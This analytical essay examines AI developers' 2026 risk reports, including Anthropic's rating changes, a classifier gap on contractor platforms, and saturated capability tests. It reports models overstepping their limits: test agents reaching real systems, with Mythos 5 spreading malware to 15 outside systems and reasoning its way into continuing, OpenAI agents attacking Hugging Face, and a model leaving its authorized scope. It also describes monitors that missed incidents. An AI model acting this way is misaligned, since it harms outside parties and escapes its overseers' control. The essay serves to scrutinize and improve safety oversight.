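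Anthropic built the August argument from eight claims, most with their own verbal rating. For example, it judged severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations to be "very unlikely". It judged the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts to be "low", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment "likely to be mitigated". Both The Next Web and thezvi quote Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low". In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the "low" rating and attributed it to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" from cybersecurity evaluations.

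The August report covered the period up to July 15, and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30. Anthropic could have left them for its next report, up to six months later, so it deserves some credit for taking them into account immediately.

### Whether doubt alone should raise a rating

The Next Web misleadingly describes the August change as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence. An incident that surprises a developer is evidence about how far to trust the developer's argument. Ord and colleagues showed that a small chance that an argument is wrong can matter more than the risk if the argument is right.

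Suppose "very low" means a risk below 1 in 1,000 and "low" means below 1 in 100. An analyst is assessing an argument that the risk is 1 in 2,000, and believes the risk would be 1 in 20 if the argument were unsound.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Total risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Just under 1 in 1,000 | Very low |
| 5 percent | About 3 in 1,000 | Low |
| 20 percent | Just over 1 in 100 | Above low |

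An incident that raises the chance of a flaw from 1 to 5 percent should therefore raise the rating, even if the analyst can't yet say which step is wrong. Anthropic's change was sound in that respect.

It is much harder to judge whether one step up was enough. Anthropic's ratings have no strict definitions, as thezvi points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company's doubts correspond to the second or third row of the table. He is inclined to call the risk "medium" and considers "very low" misleading at best.

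He also finds an inconsistency. One of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone corrupting the training data, is "low". The overall risk can't be "very low" if it includes a risk that is "low". Anthropic uses the claim to justify limiting its analysis to misalignment that arises by accident. That removes the contradiction, but the "very low" rating would then exclude a risk that the company considers larger.

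A more practical weakness is that citing general uncertainty doesn't show which claim failed. The incidents cast particular doubt on the claims that Anthropic's tests would reveal dangerous tendencies and that its monitoring would detect dangerous acts. Thezvi doubts the claim about monitoring because Anthropic's staff had overlooked real break-ins until they reviewed old transcripts. He also rejects the claim that misalignment that every test missed would still be "somewhat likely to be mitigated", because a developer can't easily plan for something it hasn't detected.

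Anthropic changed the final rating in response to the incidents without recomputing it, which would have meant rating those claims again and drawing a new conclusion from them. This was a reasonable precaution for a report due two weeks after the disclosures, but it gives the next analyst no test for when the rating can be lowered. If the doubt is about monitoring, for instance, a series of successful trials of the monitors should reduce it, but a clean audit of the next model should not.

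People inside Anthropic also disagreed about the decision. The company had Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the review described the increase as "genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides. The review criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that with more time it would have addressed some of them in more detail.

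### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic also corrected an older rating in the same report. In February 2026, it had rated the risk of its models helping someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low". In August, it retroactively changed the February rating to "low" because a condition the rating depended on was already false when the company published it.

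The condition concerned *classifiers*, programs that read conversations with a model and block those that appear dangerous. Anthropic first deployed models with the relevant classifiers in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers for use in training. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and that most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for.

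Anthropic admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Nobody had asked whether the filters worked on those platforms, so no list of validity conditions could have prompted a check. The fault had also switched off the record of suspicious conversations, so staff checking the usual logs would have found nothing wrong.

To estimate the damage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent through the platforms during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from other work. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely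 to have increased real-world risk.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point in that conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. That person's dangerous questions would have looked like assigned work. Even if all 30 transcripts reviewed came from the 378 that the model flagged, finding none concerning can't rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that about 30 of the others were. Reading all 378 would have taken little work compared with scanning 133 million exchanges.

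Correcting the February rating was still the right response, because anyone who relied on it between February and August can now reconsider their decisions. Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That doubt applies to every rating that assumes a safeguard is running, and the company can reduce it only by checking the other safeguards.

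In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had used models outside their assigned work. The unauthorized access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but a bound on this kind of misuse has to allow for the time a fault goes unnoticed as well as the time staff take to fix it.

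### Research tests that no longer gave a ceiling

Anthropic's rating for automated research lost some of its support, though no safeguard had failed. By February, most of Anthropic's tests in this area were *saturated*, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to show further improvement. The company therefore relied on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher.

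METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the February report. In a footnote to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that one of the people surveyed had never directly answered the question about replacing such a researcher within three months. One missing answer in 16 matters here because the survey was the main evidence, not a supplement to good tests. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the report in line with the updated review.

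By August, Anthropic's models still didn't meet its threshold for extra safeguards. Anthropic rated the risk as "low", but Webull reported that the company was less confident in this rating than before. In February Anthropic had argued that the risk was "very low", yet the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as staying at "low". Recording the old rating, the new rating and the date of the change would prevent this confusion.

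Anthropic also introduced a harder test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems from the company's past work that staff have since solved. The company left out problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, and estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

| Model | CoBench score, as reported by thezvi |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8 percent |
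| Mythos 5 | 50.3 percent |
| Model 2, for internal use only | 62.8 percent |

Models score somewhat further below a limit on the new test, so it can detect progress that the old tests missed. But the scores are hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did better than the later Mythos 5, even though the test left out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which should have lowered its score compared with other models. Either the test is noisy or the two models have different strengths. Model 2 scored eight points higher than Mythos Preview, and three more gains of that size would take a model past 85 percent.

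Like the tests it supplements, CoBench gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The 85 percent estimate is Anthropic's own. A model might also speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could replace the staff. Anthropic measures this speedup separately and reports that AI has made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. For the more recent Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR's external testing was consistent with a rating of "low", which is better support than another internal survey would have been.

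When a model saturates a test, the test no longer puts an upper bound on the model's ability. Until a harder test or another argument provides a new bound, the pessimistic assumption is that the model has the ability in question. Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August and held the new rating with less confidence, but this was a smaller change than that assumption would require.

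### Test environments that were not isolated

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to attack practice targets, usually with its normal cybersecurity safeguards switched off. These tests are safe only if the model can't reach real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed tests in which the model could reach them.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Treating them as 1,200 independent tests would therefore have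 been a mistake, because agents that communicate can all fail together.

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents of unauthorized access to real systems, the earliest from April. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found another incident from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

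The same partner company had built all the evaluations involved. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The incidents comprised seven test runs, four of which involved attacks on the same target. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ended up on 15 outside systems.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. That average doesn't bound the rate in the situation where the incidents occurred, because most of the transcripts came from quite different work. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to in about 30 percent. These figures may not apply to real systems, because the models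 were in a simulation and the newer ones stated that they believed they were. But the figures show how far a rate can rise when a rare situation becomes the usual one. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. On July 30 it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that the real internet was part of the exercise. After further study in September, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers made it unambiguous that the systems were real. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims" about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

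If isolation had been the only problem, a developer could restore a bound that relies on it by repairing the setup. But if the model is also willing to cause harm when it has reason to think a target is real, the assumed probability of an attempt was too low, and that error affects deployments where the model has internet access for good reasons. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack and other safeguards are active.

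A separate incident suggests that better isolation would not be enough. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote that the agents had targeted real people and organizations.

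Both companies restricted their work before they had a complete explanation. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It has since added tests based on the incidents and set requirements for outside partners that test models without cybersecurity safeguards.

Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's later tests address this objection only in part. The company found that its new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the same behavior, but that new monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic already knew about the behavior it tested for, so the results can't show how well the monitors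 would detect other behavior. The company also admitted that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted work on an unreleased model when it could no longer support an upper bound on the model's risk, before it knew whether the risk had increased. Its safety framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and the more serious Critical. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

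OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 1, more than three weeks after the restrictions began, it determined that Astra had reached the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure to impose the restrictions, staff would have used the model during those weeks under controls designed for a less capable one.

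A developer should treat a capability it can't exclude this way, although doing so will sometimes cause an unnecessary delay. The later determination about Astra supported the precaution, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such pauses would prove necessary.

After the determination, OpenAI could no longer claim that Astra lacked the ability, so the case for releasing it depended on controls. OpenAI limited the full cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers. On September 3, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, starting with selected organizations. The risk bound now depends on the refusals working, the testers being trustworthy and nobody else getting the full version.

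AISI later tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't apply to the public version, which has its classifiers on. But if the ratio between the two models were the same in real use, Astra's classifiers would have about 4.6 times as many attacks to block, and the share they could acceptably let through would fall to about a fifth of what it was before.

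At the end of September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Restricting what users may ask for would do little to prevent this, since the model could exceed its scope during an ordinary task.

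Anthropic likewise doesn't plan to release Model 2, although Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model inside the company removes the risk of misuse by customers but not the risk of sabotage, which depends on how the company's own staff use the model. Thezvi, who is critical of much of Anthropic's report, wrote in August that both companies seemed to have made good release decisions so far.

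### Who noticed, and how late

Several of these failures came to light only after someone outside the company had acted.

| Failure | Delay before the developer knew | What came before the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of OpenAI's agents | About a week | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| Contractors' access to Anthropic's models | Up to several weeks | An outsider sent a tip |
| Isolation in Anthropic's tests from April | About three months for the earliest | OpenAI disclosed its own failure |
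| Isolation in Anthropic's test from January | About seven months | Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR |

None of these discoveries came from a scheduled review of a risk rating. To find such failures sooner, a developer could check its conditions directly, for example by trying to reach an outside address from a supposedly isolated environment before each test.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the faults that take longest to find are the least likely to be in it. Suppose faults arise at a steady rate and take two years to discover on average, with the same chance of discovery every month. After the first year, the developer would know about only 21 percent of the faults that had arisen. The average delay for those would be less than four months, so a developer that relied on this figure would badly underestimate how long its safeguards can be off.

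For the same reason, nobody can use these cases to work out how often ratings are wrong or which company is safer. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. The rivals may have fewer gaps, or may not have looked as hard. Anthropic says it made its disclosures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Readers who treat each disclosure as proof of unusual carelessness will discourage further disclosures.

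A single case can still disprove a general claim. After the July 2026 case and the classifier gap, analysts can no longer assume that a test environment is isolated just because its instructions describe it that way, or that a safeguard covers every route to a model. These findings are useful even without a rate of occurrence, because other developers can check their own systems for the same conditions.

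Outside review can make self-reporting more reliable, depending on what the reviewers are allowed to examine. On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relies solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

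This kind of review can test whether a rating follows from the evidence presented, but it could not have found the classifier gap in February because Anthropic's report didn't cover the platforms where the gap existed. METR's separate investigation of the four incidents has a better chance of finding omissions. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks.
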